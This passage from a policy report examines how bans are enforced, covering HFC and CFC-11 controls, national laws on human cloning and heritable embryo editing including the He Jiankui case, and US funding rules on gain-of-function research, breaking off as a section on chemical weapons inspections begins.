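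Monitoring stations are also scarce in the Global South, so a new source there could go untraced. The parties set aside $400,000 in 2025 and another $100,000 for 2026 to look for suitable sites. In November 2026 they discussed who would pay for new stations, who would share the data and who would be liable, but did not agree on how to run the stations. Existing stations may also be at risk. IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows the negotiations, reported in 2025 that an environmental group had warned delegates about planned cuts to staff and budgets at NASA and NOAA.

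Smuggling also continues. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports campaigners' complaints that illegal and mislabelled refrigerants endanger technicians across Africa. African governments proposed better licensing and more training for customs officers, but the November 2026 meeting ended without a decision on illegal trade.

The HFC cuts have started well despite these problems. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

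### How much the substitutes explain

Sceptics can argue that the ban held because industry had substitutes to sell. DuPont cut back its search for them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely. It supported international limits that year, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. It stood to earn more per tonne from the replacements. Once the large producers had invested in replacements, they wanted customs officers to catch smugglers who undercut them.

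This is largely right, although DuPont's timing suggests that the prospect of a ban also helped to create the substitutes. Some of the chemicals were much harder to replace than others, which allows a rough test of how much substitutes mattered. Methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil, was due to be phased out in industrialised countries in 2005. American strawberry and tomato growers said that nothing else worked as well, and the parties allowed the United States about 9,500 tonnes that year, 37 percent of what it had used in 1991. The growers kept their exemptions for more than a decade. Nobody had to force them to comply, because the parties had loosened the ban until the growers could accept it.

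Aircraft makers have had a similar problem with halon 1301, which puts out fires in cargo holds. Industrialised countries stopped making it in 1994, but airlines still depend on recycled supplies. In 2025 the parties noted only that at least one alternative for new aircraft "might soon be available". The ban on production held without a full substitute because a large stock already existed and the treaty allows people to keep using it.

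The CFC-11 episode is the best evidence that enforcement also mattered. Foam makers in eastern China had legal substitutes, but some went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper and they did not expect to be caught. Between 2017 and 2019, the chance of getting caught rose while the substitutes stayed much the same, and the region's annual emissions fell by about 10,000 tonnes.

Even so, the illegal emissions were small. The rise that Montzka and colleagues found was less than 4 percent of the late-1980s peak, when CFC-11 emissions were around 350,000 tonnes a year. By the time inspectors and air samplers had to deal with cheats, nearly all customers had already switched to substitutes. A small enforcement system has coped with the remaining few percent, though slowly and with help from scientists whom the treaty does not employ. The ozone record cannot show how that system would cope if most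 customers still wanted the banned product.

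## How bans on human cloning and embryo editing are enforced

Governments that ban human cloning and heritable genome editing rely on regulating fertility clinics, which most of them already did for other reasons, and on people disclosing violations. Air samplers on two islands detected the secret production of CFC-11, but an illegal pregnancy releases nothing that an instrument could pick up, and a cloned or genetically edited child looks like any other.

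Reproductive cloning means making a baby with the same genes as an existing person. A scientist replaces an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from that person. If the egg starts to divide, a doctor can place the embryo in a womb. Research cloning begins the same way, but scientists take stem cells from the embryo after a few days and never try to start a pregnancy. Embryo editing usually begins with ordinary IVF, in which a clinic fertilises eggs in a laboratory. An embryologist adds CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, when the egg is fertilised or soon after.

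### A patchwork of laws

The only treaty devoted to cloning is a regional protocol opened in 1998 by the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states. It forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Neither the protocol nor its parent treaty, which also forbids changing the genes of descendants, has inspectors. According to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025), 24 countries had ratified the protocol by November 2025, and nine more had signed without ratifying. The parent treaty had 31 ratifications.

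Whether a country has ratified the Council of Europe's protocol on human cloning is a poor guide to its own law. Britain and Germany never signed the protocol, and France never ratified it, yet all three make reproductive cloning a crime, punishable in France by up to 30 years in prison.

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding worldwide ban on human reproductive cloning. Langlois (2017) explains in *The global governance of human cloning* that the talks failed because governments disagreed about research cloning. Some feared that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning, while those that wanted research cloning refused to ban both. In March 2005, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. It calls on governments to prohibit human cloning that is "incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life,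 but it doesn't make clear whether this includes research cloning.

The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent. According to the United Nations record of the debate, China, India and France voted no while repeating that they opposed reproductive cloning. Norway also voted no, even though its own law forbade both reproductive and therapeutic cloning.

When UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, tried again, its advisers recommended a treaty in 2008, dropped the idea in 2009, revived it in 2010 and gave up in 2011. Member states were more favourable in 2015, but Langlois found no practical progress after that. Governments agreed on what they wanted to stop but failed to ban it worldwide because some of them valued another use of the same laboratory step.

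Counts of national bans vary with the date and the definition. The Center for Genetics and Society's undated *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46 countries, the United Nations University counted more than 50 in 2007, and the Iranian review *Cloning* gives about 70 for 2015. None is a current register, but they suggest that well over half of all countries had no specific ban in 2015.

The best survey of embryo-editing policies, by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, covers 106 countries. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021), which reproduces part of the survey's summary, reports that 96 of them had a relevant policy. In the full survey, 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. Some of these policies are only guidelines, which may carry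 no criminal penalty.

| Country | Placing a cloned or edited embryo in a womb | Longest prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Crime | 15 years |
| Britain | Crime | 10 years |
| China | Crime since 2021, in serious cases | 7 years |
| Germany | Crime | 5 years |
| United States | No specific federal crime | None specific to either act |

The US House of Representatives passed bills to ban human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate never did. *Part Four*, The New Atlantis' history of American cloning policy, records that none of the bills introduced after the birth of Dolly the sheep became law. In 2002, the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended an enforceable ban with substantial penalties (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

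American federal law restricts human cloning and embryo editing through funding limits and drug regulation. The Dickey Amendment, which Congress has attached to spending bills since the 1990s, denies federal funds to research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) suggests such funding bans as a model for restricting other technologies. Funding bans cost almost nothing to run, but they don't cover privately funded research.

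The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also says that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission, a claim that no court has tested. In 2015, Congress added a rule that stops the FDA from considering applications for trials involving edited embryos. Both this rule and the Dickey Amendment lapse unless Congress renews them. Some states go further. For example, California can fine a company $1 million or more for reproductive cloning.

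A New York fertility doctor, John Zhang, showed how easily a clinic can get around the American rules. In 2016 he announced the birth of a boy whose embryo he had made by moving the mother's nucleus into a donor's egg, so that the child would not inherit her mitochondrial disease. The FDA treats this as a heritable change. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York but transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA wrote to him in August 2017, more than a year after the birth, to tell him to stop marketing the procedure.

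### Licensing the clinics

Governments enforce both bans through fertility clinics, because anyone who wants to create a cloned or gene-edited baby needs human eggs, an embryologist, a laboratory that can keep embryos alive and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy.

Britain allows human embryos to be created outside the body only on licensed premises. The regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), has about 75 staff and spends around £8 million a year, mostly from clinic fees. It oversees roughly 130 clinics and research laboratories. A licence normally lasts four years and inspectors visit at least every two years, or about 65 routine visits a year. British clinics carried out about 77,500 IVF cycles in 2023, so the regulator costs about £100 per cycle.

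The UK Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to regulate IVF and embryo research. Most of its work concerns safety, consent and record-keeping, and very little involves enforcing the bans on cloning and embryo editing.

Clinics must record what happens to every embryo, and inspectors check a sample of those records against consent forms and the contents of storage tanks. These checks could expose a missing embryo or an unlicensed project. They would probably miss an embryologist who edited an embryo and recorded it as a normal one, because the numbers would still match and inspectors do not sequence embryos. The system depends more on deterrence than on inspection. The clinic could lose its licence, the doctor could lose the right to practise, and either the doctor or the embryologist could go to prison, so each has a good reason to refuse to take part.

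Licensing can also fail because of how the law defines an embryo. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts that, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the HFEA announced that cloning required a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment. The Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, went to court to argue that the law did not cover cloning. In November 2001 a judge agreed, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation and a cloned embryo is made without it. Within three weeks, Parliament passed a short act banning reproductive cloning. Higher courts later overturned the ruling. The present law lists the kinds of embryo that doctors may transfer, and the list excludes clones and nearly all genetically altered embryos.

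Other countries' laws may have similar gaps. Langlois points out that most bans refer to the transfer of a body cell's nucleus, so newer techniques may fall outside them. Such bans could also be too broad. In 2025 researchers in Oregon used nuclear transfer to make eggs from skin cells, then discarded half the chromosomes and fertilised the eggs. A child born this way would have two genetic parents and would not be a clone, but a law against nuclear transfer might still forbid the procedure.

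Hospitals and universities also have ethics committees, which review proposed experiments on people. A committee can reject a dangerous plan, but it usually sees only what researchers submit. Funding agencies can cut off grants, and journals can refuse papers. These penalties matter a great deal to a scientist who wants a normal career but very little to a private company that does not intend to publish.

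### Why nobody has verified a human clone

Lin (2026), in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, reports no scientific evidence that anyone has cloned a human being, though several people have claimed to have tried. In December 2002 a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a clone called Eve but never let independent scientists test her DNA. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said that he had placed 11 cloned embryos in four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. He worked at a secret location, probably one where human cloning was not banned.

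The law cannot be the whole explanation, since many countries had no ban when these people made their claims. Low demand explains more. Infertile couples can usually use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few people want a genetic copy of themselves. Still, some dog owners pay about $50,000 to clone a pet, and a few bereaved parents would presumably pay more to clone a child.

The strongest reason is that cloning usually fails.

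| Animal and year of report | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births | Survived infancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep (Dolly), 1997 | 29 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, 2005 | 1,095 | 123 | 2 | 1 |
| Long-tailed macaque, from fetal cells, 2018 | 79 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaque, from adult cells, 2018 | 181 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus macaque, 2024 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the failures in the Dolly experiment came before transfer, as only 29 of the 277 reconstructed eggs became embryos fit to implant. The macaque results are the most relevant to humans. Using cells from a fetus, researchers in Shanghai needed 127 eggs and 21 surrogates to produce two healthy monkeys. With cells from adults, which anyone copying a grown person would have to use, they achieved 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates but only two live births, and both infants died within days.

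The 2024 rhesus result looks much better, at one survivor from 11 transferred embryos, but one animal is weak evidence of the true rate. The researchers gave the clone a placenta from a normal embryo, because defective placentas kill many clones. Doing the same in humans would use up a normal embryo for each attempt. Success rates in cattle are higher, and scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the first stage already works in humans. Future improvements could therefore remove much of the protection that the high failure rate now provides.

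Low success rates also make secrecy harder, because more people have to be involved. Suppose each person has an independent 2 percent chance of telling a journalist. If a cloning project needs 42 surrogates, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one does. An editing project with one couple and five staff has only a 13 percent chance of exposure. The 2 percent is invented, but the comparison shows why the absence of a known clone is better evidence that none exists than the absence of a second known embryo editor.

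Similar laws cover embryo editing and human cloning, and both rely on the same clinics. Editing adds one or two steps to ordinary IVF, and someone used it to produce babies within six years of the invention of CRISPR editing. There has been no credible report of a cloned baby in the three decades since Dolly the sheep. The techniques differ in other ways, including what they offer parents, but the contrast suggests that technical difficulty has done more than the law to prevent cloning.

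### The He Jiankui case

In 2017, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR to try to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to infect cells, so that the children would resist the virus. The children had little to gain, since clinics can already wash sperm to prevent the father from passing on HIV. One woman gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another gave birth to a third edited child the following year.

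Each of the usual controls failed to stop He Jiankui. He raised his own money, so funding agencies had no say. A Chinese court found that he and his colleagues had forged an ethics committee's approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from this kind of fertility treatment, so the team had other men take the blood tests. Clinic doctors then transferred the embryos without knowing they had been edited. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and one heard about the pregnancy months before the twins were born, but none alerted the public.

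He Jiankui largely exposed the project himself. In November 2018, after the gene-edited twins were born, his team entered the trial in a public Chinese registry. Antonio Regalado, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found the documents and published the story on 25 November. He Jiankui then released videos announcing the births and spoke three days later at a gene-editing summit in Hong Kong. He wanted credit for a scientific first, which made him much easier to find than someone who only wanted to sell a service.

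At the time, China banned the procedure through health ministry guidelines that carried no specific criminal penalty. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (2020) lists China as one of four countries, out of 39 surveyed, that relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws. Prosecutors therefore charged He with practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The university had already dismissed him, and health officials banned him from fertility work for life.

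Chinese law changed quickly after that. The Civil Code that took effect in January 2021 requires work on human genes and embryos to follow national rules and respect ethics. An amendment to the criminal law in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to three years in prison for serious cases and seven for especially serious ones. In 2024 the science ministry issued ethics guidelines that again ruled out clinical use of heritable editing.

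These laws work better for punishing violations than for detecting them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) reports that leading Chinese ethicists responded to the scandal by calling for registration and monitoring as well as regulation. A register helps officials supervise honest researchers, but He Jiankui registered only when he was ready for publicity, and a more secretive doctor would not register at all.

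### New companies and the call for a ten-year halt

In May 2025 three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies, including the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The call has no legal force. Many of the organisations' members edit patients' cells in ways that the patients' children do not inherit, and another scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

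Private investors were meanwhile funding work on embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, announced in 2025 that it would develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease, starting with tests in animals. In October 2025, Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing could be safe, and said it would not rush into human trials. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules might allow embryo editing.

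So far, couples who carry a harmful gene have had a good legal alternative to embryo editing. Clinics can test their IVF embryos and transfer one that did not inherit the disease, which works for nearly all such couples. Demand for editing could grow if it offered something that testing cannot. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in *Nature* in January 2025 that changing a fairly small number of DNA variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. Their model assumes that scientists know which variants cause disease and can change them all without errors, which nobody can yet do.

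International rules have changed little. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 that proposed registries, a confidential way to report misconduct and a review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026) found that no review had been published by the end of 2025, and described the worldwide system as fragmented and largely voluntary.

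China tightened its rules on 1 May 2026, when a regulation took effect that requires hospitals to report clinical studies of new biomedical techniques to the national health authorities. The regulation gives officials more information about Chinese hospitals, but it does not apply to a foreign company that looks for a clinic in a country with weaker rules.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* suggests that the bans on cloning and heritable editing may last until governments can no longer enforce them. For editing, that could happen if the technique became reliable enough for an ordinary IVF clinic to offer discreetly. The world has several thousand such clinics, many of them in countries with no equivalent of the HFEA.

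### What late detection can protect

Officials learned about He's experiment too late to protect the twins. The scientist went to prison, but doctors cannot reliably reverse an edit that is present throughout the body. The effects of the changes are uncertain because neither girl received the well-studied natural mutation that He was trying to imitate. The authorities could offer the twins medical care and keep their names private, but monitoring their health more closely would intrude on their lives.

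Late detection protects the rest of the population much better than it protects the people born with the edit, because a heritable edit spreads only through reproduction. Someone who carries an edit on one of their two copies of a gene has a 50 percent chance of passing it to each child. A carrier with two children therefore passes it to one of them on average, so the number of carriers stays small for centuries unless the edit affects how many children people have. This gives governments decades to respond to a few violations, which they would not have if the banned activity released a contagious virus.

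Exposure can also stop a project before it grows. He Jiankui had enrolled several more couples in his embryo-editing project, and the investigation ended his work with them. His exposure probably deterred other scientists with careers to lose. Exposure would do less to deter a clinic whose customers want privacy and whose government does not object, since even a full confession might not lead to prosecution.

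## How limits on gain-of-function research are enforced

No treaty bans gain-of-function research. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons but allows peaceful experiments. Researchers have limited the work by agreeing to pause it, and governments, above all that of the United States, have limited it by attaching conditions to research funding. An American virologist who breaks the federal rules on gain-of-function research mainly risks losing grants, while an embryologist can go to prison for breaking the British law on cloning.

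Supporters of gain-of-function research say it shows which changes to watch for in wild viruses and helps in designing vaccines. Critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. That fear grew after COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed.

### From a voluntary pause to a funding ban

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on altered bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. The journals asked the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the security risk. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results for security reasons.

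In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to this work. The halt lasted more than eight months according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, but about a year according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, which dates its end to January 2013. Nobody policed the halt. As with the recombinant-DNA pause of 1974, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who ran the leading ones had signed the announcement.

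The next pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Dozens of staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. In October the government stopped funding projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that the pause covered every federal agency, so that researchers couldn't take a blocked project to another. An agency head could still let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

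The pause stopped 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The government asked privately funded scientists to stop too, but could not make them.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began sending the riskiest proposals to a panel of officials before funding them. By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three. It approved two bird flu projects in 2018, led by Fouchier and Kawaoka, and the public learned of the approvals from the journal *Science* the next year.

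The panel's three reviews in over three years could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work. Consistent with this, Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had earlier checked a few hundred projects on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and found that only a handful needed special attention. But the panel saw only the proposals that funding agencies sent it, so it would also have had few reviews if the agencies were overlooking risky work.

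In May 2024 the White House announced new rules for risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. They would have sent more studies to special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

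NIH carried out the suspension by asking grantees to check their own work for gain-of-function research. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice issued on 18 June, gave them 12 days. The agency ended funding for such research abroad and suspended it at home, according to COSSA's *NIH Suspends Gain of Function Research*. Forty projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

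The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research instead of sending it for review. It covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules concentrated on listed germs or those able to cause a pandemic. It also bans federal funding for research in "countries of concern".

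Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until the agency issues its own guidance, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue that guidance (until 17 November 2026), but another gives them 180 days (until 16 January 2027). NIH does not appear to have published the guidance by early December.

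The 2014 pause, Barnett's example of a short-lived moratorium, has thus given way to a broader ban with no end date.

### How withholding money works

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist in charge of a project must declare in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the work is or might become dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. A funding agency that wants to support the project then sends the full assessment to a single federal review body, which should answer within 90 days. The agency may fund the project only if that body concludes it falls outside the ban.

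After the grant arrives, the institution's committee must check each reviewed project at least once a year. If any project starts to look like banned research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and eligibility for more for up to five years.

The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless. If it audited a quarter at random, someone who filed one false declaration a year would have a 76 percent chance of being audited at least once in five years (1 − 0.75⁵). The chance of getting caught is lower, because an auditor reading a proposal sees what the scientist planned and may never learn what happened in the laboratory.

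A researcher's colleagues are better placed than inspectors to know about violations. Grants will now have to state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns that false certifications could therefore lead to claims under the False Claims Act. That law lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf, recover up to three times its loss and keep 15 to 30 percent of the proceeds. A laboratory technician who sued over a fraudulent $2 million grant could receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million. The government would pay for information only when it proved useful, instead of employing inspectors to look for it.

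Universities do most of the work. NIH supports more than 2,500 institutions, and the policy is unclear about whether all of them need a review committee or only those that handle potentially dangerous research. The committees will have at least 12,500 part-time members if every institution needs one, or at least 1,000 if only 200 do. The federal government needs only one review body and some staff at the funding agencies, because it can make universities do the rest as a condition of their grants.

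Governments enforce limits on gain-of-function research through public funding. This works because high-containment laboratories are expensive and most scientists who use them depend on government grants. In both 2014 and 2025, officials stopped dozens of projects within weeks by sending notices.

### Private money and other countries

A laboratory that takes no federal money can ignore the policy, though doing so may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. A university that does take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only strongly encourages it to prevent that work and does not require it to. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

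The 2024 rules also used universities' dependence on federal money. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that institutions receiving any federal money for life-science research were supposed to apply similar oversight to their privately funded scientists. Such private funding is possible, since they also reported that cryptocurrency investors had put money into pandemic research.

Officials may not know that a private laboratory exists. In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building housed an unlicensed laboratory, run by a company that sold medical tests, with vials labelled as containing dangerous germs. There is no evidence that anyone there did gain-of-function research, but if they had, a funding rule would have had no effect.

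Congress has closed only part of this gap. A December 2022 law bars the health department from funding foreign organisations to research potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern. The Risky Research Review Act, which Senator Rand Paul reintroduced in 2025, would give an independent board a veto over federal funding for high-risk research but, like the 2022 law, would not regulate privately funded work. Florida went further in 2023 by banning research likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it.

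American funding rules can affect work abroad, but American officials have little power to check it. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. When NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks, EcoHealth could not get them. In January 2025, after years of dispute, the US government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, but American officials still could not inspect the laboratory.

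Other governments have their own rules. China, for example, has required approval or registration for higher-risk biotechnology research since 2021. But another country is free to fund experiments the United States has banned.

### The laboratories that inspectors do visit

The United States regulates possession of dangerous germs much more strictly, regardless of who funds the research. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires a laboratory to register before holding any of more than 60 listed germs and toxins. The FBI screens everyone who will have access, and inspectors check security, training and inventories. Knowingly possessing a listed agent without registration can bring up to five years in prison.

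In recent years about 230 organisations have been registered and roughly 8,000 people have had permission to handle the agents. Inspectors make about 100 to 200 visits a year. If each of 150 visits took three inspectors three weeks, including preparation and the report, the programme would need about 30 full-time inspectors. The total staff is larger because the programme also needs people to handle registrations, transfers and incident reports, but it is still a small agency by American standards.

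| | Gain-of-function funding rules | Select-agent programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life-science money | Anyone who holds a listed germ or toxin |
| What officials control | Experiments that may have dangerous results | Possession, use and transfer |
| Who does most of the checking | Scientists and university committees | Federal inspectors |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding | Fines, closure or prison |
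| Main gap | Private and foreign laboratories | Unlisted or undeclared germs |

The programme has weaknesses that inspections alone could not fix. The CDC laboratory behind the 2014 anthrax accident was registered. The smallpox vials had sat undeclared for decades, and inspectors who check a laboratory's freezers against its inventory have no reason to search an unregistered storeroom. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's infection in 2006. An outside campaigner exposed the infection the next year through public-records requests. The CDC then suspended the university's work on listed agents, and the university paid a $1 million penalty.

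Registration would also be a poor substitute for the funding rules because it covers only listed germs, and the list includes neither MERS nor the ordinary virus that causes COVID-19. A registered laboratory needs special approval for only a few kinds of experiment. The 2026 policy leaves the registration programme in place, so a federally funded scientist who works with a listed germ has to satisfy both systems.

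NIH separately plans to extend its general safety rules, which grew out of the 1974 pause, from genetically engineered material to all biohazards. NIH (2026) says the new rules would remain a condition of its grants, so they would cover more experiments but no additional privately funded laboratories.

### A rule that depends on a forecast

Gain-of-function research is harder to define than CFC-11, which inspectors can test for, or the placing of a cloned embryo in a womb, which the law can forbid doctors to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* explains that the research, in the broad scientific sense, includes any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often happen naturally. Officials want to restrict only the small, dangerous part of this research, but whether an experiment belongs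 to that part depends on its result, which nobody knows beforehand.

Successive rules have dealt with this by relying on expert forecasts. The 2014 pause applied to what experts could "reasonably" anticipate. The 2017 system covered enhanced versions of pathogens that were "likely highly transmissible" and "likely highly virulent", according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. That wording left room to argue that the COVID-19 virus did not qualify, since it kills only a small share of the people it infects. In 2022 the advisory board proposed extending reviews to pathogens with lower death rates (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022).

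A dispute over Boston University's work on the COVID-19 virus illustrates these uncertainties. In October 2022, the university's researchers released a paper about a modified version of the virus. Officials at the NIH institute that funds infectious-disease research said the university should have consulted them first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them, and that the work had not made the virus more dangerous.

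Other scientists, including some government scientists, had altered coronaviruses in similar ways, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Karmella Haynes, a member of the advisory board, said a policy that applied to everyone would be ideal but that working out how to enforce it was beyond the board's task.

The 2026 policy sorts research into three categories by risk but sets no numerical thresholds. It bans research that has a "substantial risk" of a listed result, such as making a germ spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could also do serious harm to society. Research needs federal review if experts see a smaller but "non-trivial" chance of a listed result, and needs no such review if they think the result is possible but highly unlikely. If three experts put the chance for the same experiment at 1, 10 and 40 percent, the first might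 let it go ahead, the second might send it for review and the third might call it illegal to fund, and all three could be applying the policy correctly.

Even perfect forecasts would miss some cases. If 200 projects each had a 1 percent chance of producing a listed result, experts would be right to call each one unlikely to do so, but there would be an 87 percent chance that at least one did. The policy therefore also covers research that "achieves" such a result unexpectedly. A scientist who reports one has to stop work, while one who fails to recognise or report it risks the five-year funding ban. Reporting is therefore safer only for a scientist who thinks others might find out.

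### Too weak or too strict

Critics have long argued that the earlier policies did not stop the most dangerous experiments, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). There is some evidence for this, since the review panel examined very few projects and approved the bird flu work that had started the controversy. Some supporters of the 2024 policy thought it too narrow. In an opinion piece summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they called it the "clearest set of rules in the world" for such research but wanted Congress to extend it to all work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, regardless of who funded it.

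The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, welcomes the 2026 ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he approves of reviewing borderline cases individually because no list could anticipate everything biologists might do.

Other scientists think the government has stopped the wrong work. ASM (2025), the American microbiologists' society, wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to object to the suspension of dozens of grants. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, points out that the suspended projects had already passed scientific review and met the existing safety rules. The government wanted to tighten those rules, so meeting them does not prove that a project is safe. Suspending the tuberculosis projects is still hard to defend as pandemic prevention. As Huxiu's translation explains, the disease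 spreads fairly slowly and responds to antibiotics, and some of the other suspended projects studied antibodies without using a pathogen.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the 2026 policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has campaigned for tighter controls, is less sure. He says officials could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

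Experts on the two sides disagree widely about the danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on enhanced, transmissible influenza had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic in any year. Fouchier replied that, with the precautions his laboratory took, it would happen less than once in 33 billion years, which makes the risk more than three million times smaller. If Lipsitch and Inglesby are right, preventing a pandemic justifies stopping some useful research by mistake, but if Fouchier is right, almost any delay to vaccine or drug research does more harm than good.

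The suspensions show that a government needs very few officials to stop research it funds. To distinguish dangerous experiments from harmless ones, it needs experts who have time to read each proposal and no stake in the decision. NIH suspended the tuberculosis projects before the new federal review body existed, and more laboratory inspectors would not have corrected that mistake.

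## Bans that needed inspectorates or police: chemical weapons, nuclear material and drugs

Small offices administer the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, cloning and gain-of-function research, but these may be the easy cases. The bans on chemical weapons and on the spread of nuclear weapons have permanent international inspectorates. Nearly every country uses police, courts and prisons to enforce drug prohibition, and hundreds of millions of people still break it every year.

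### Declarations and factory visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids its 193 members to make, keep or use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The convention could not ban all the ingredients, because industry needs many of them. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ink.

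The convention therefore lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 holds dangerous chemicals that industry uses in fairly small amounts, including thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 holds those that industry makes in bulk.

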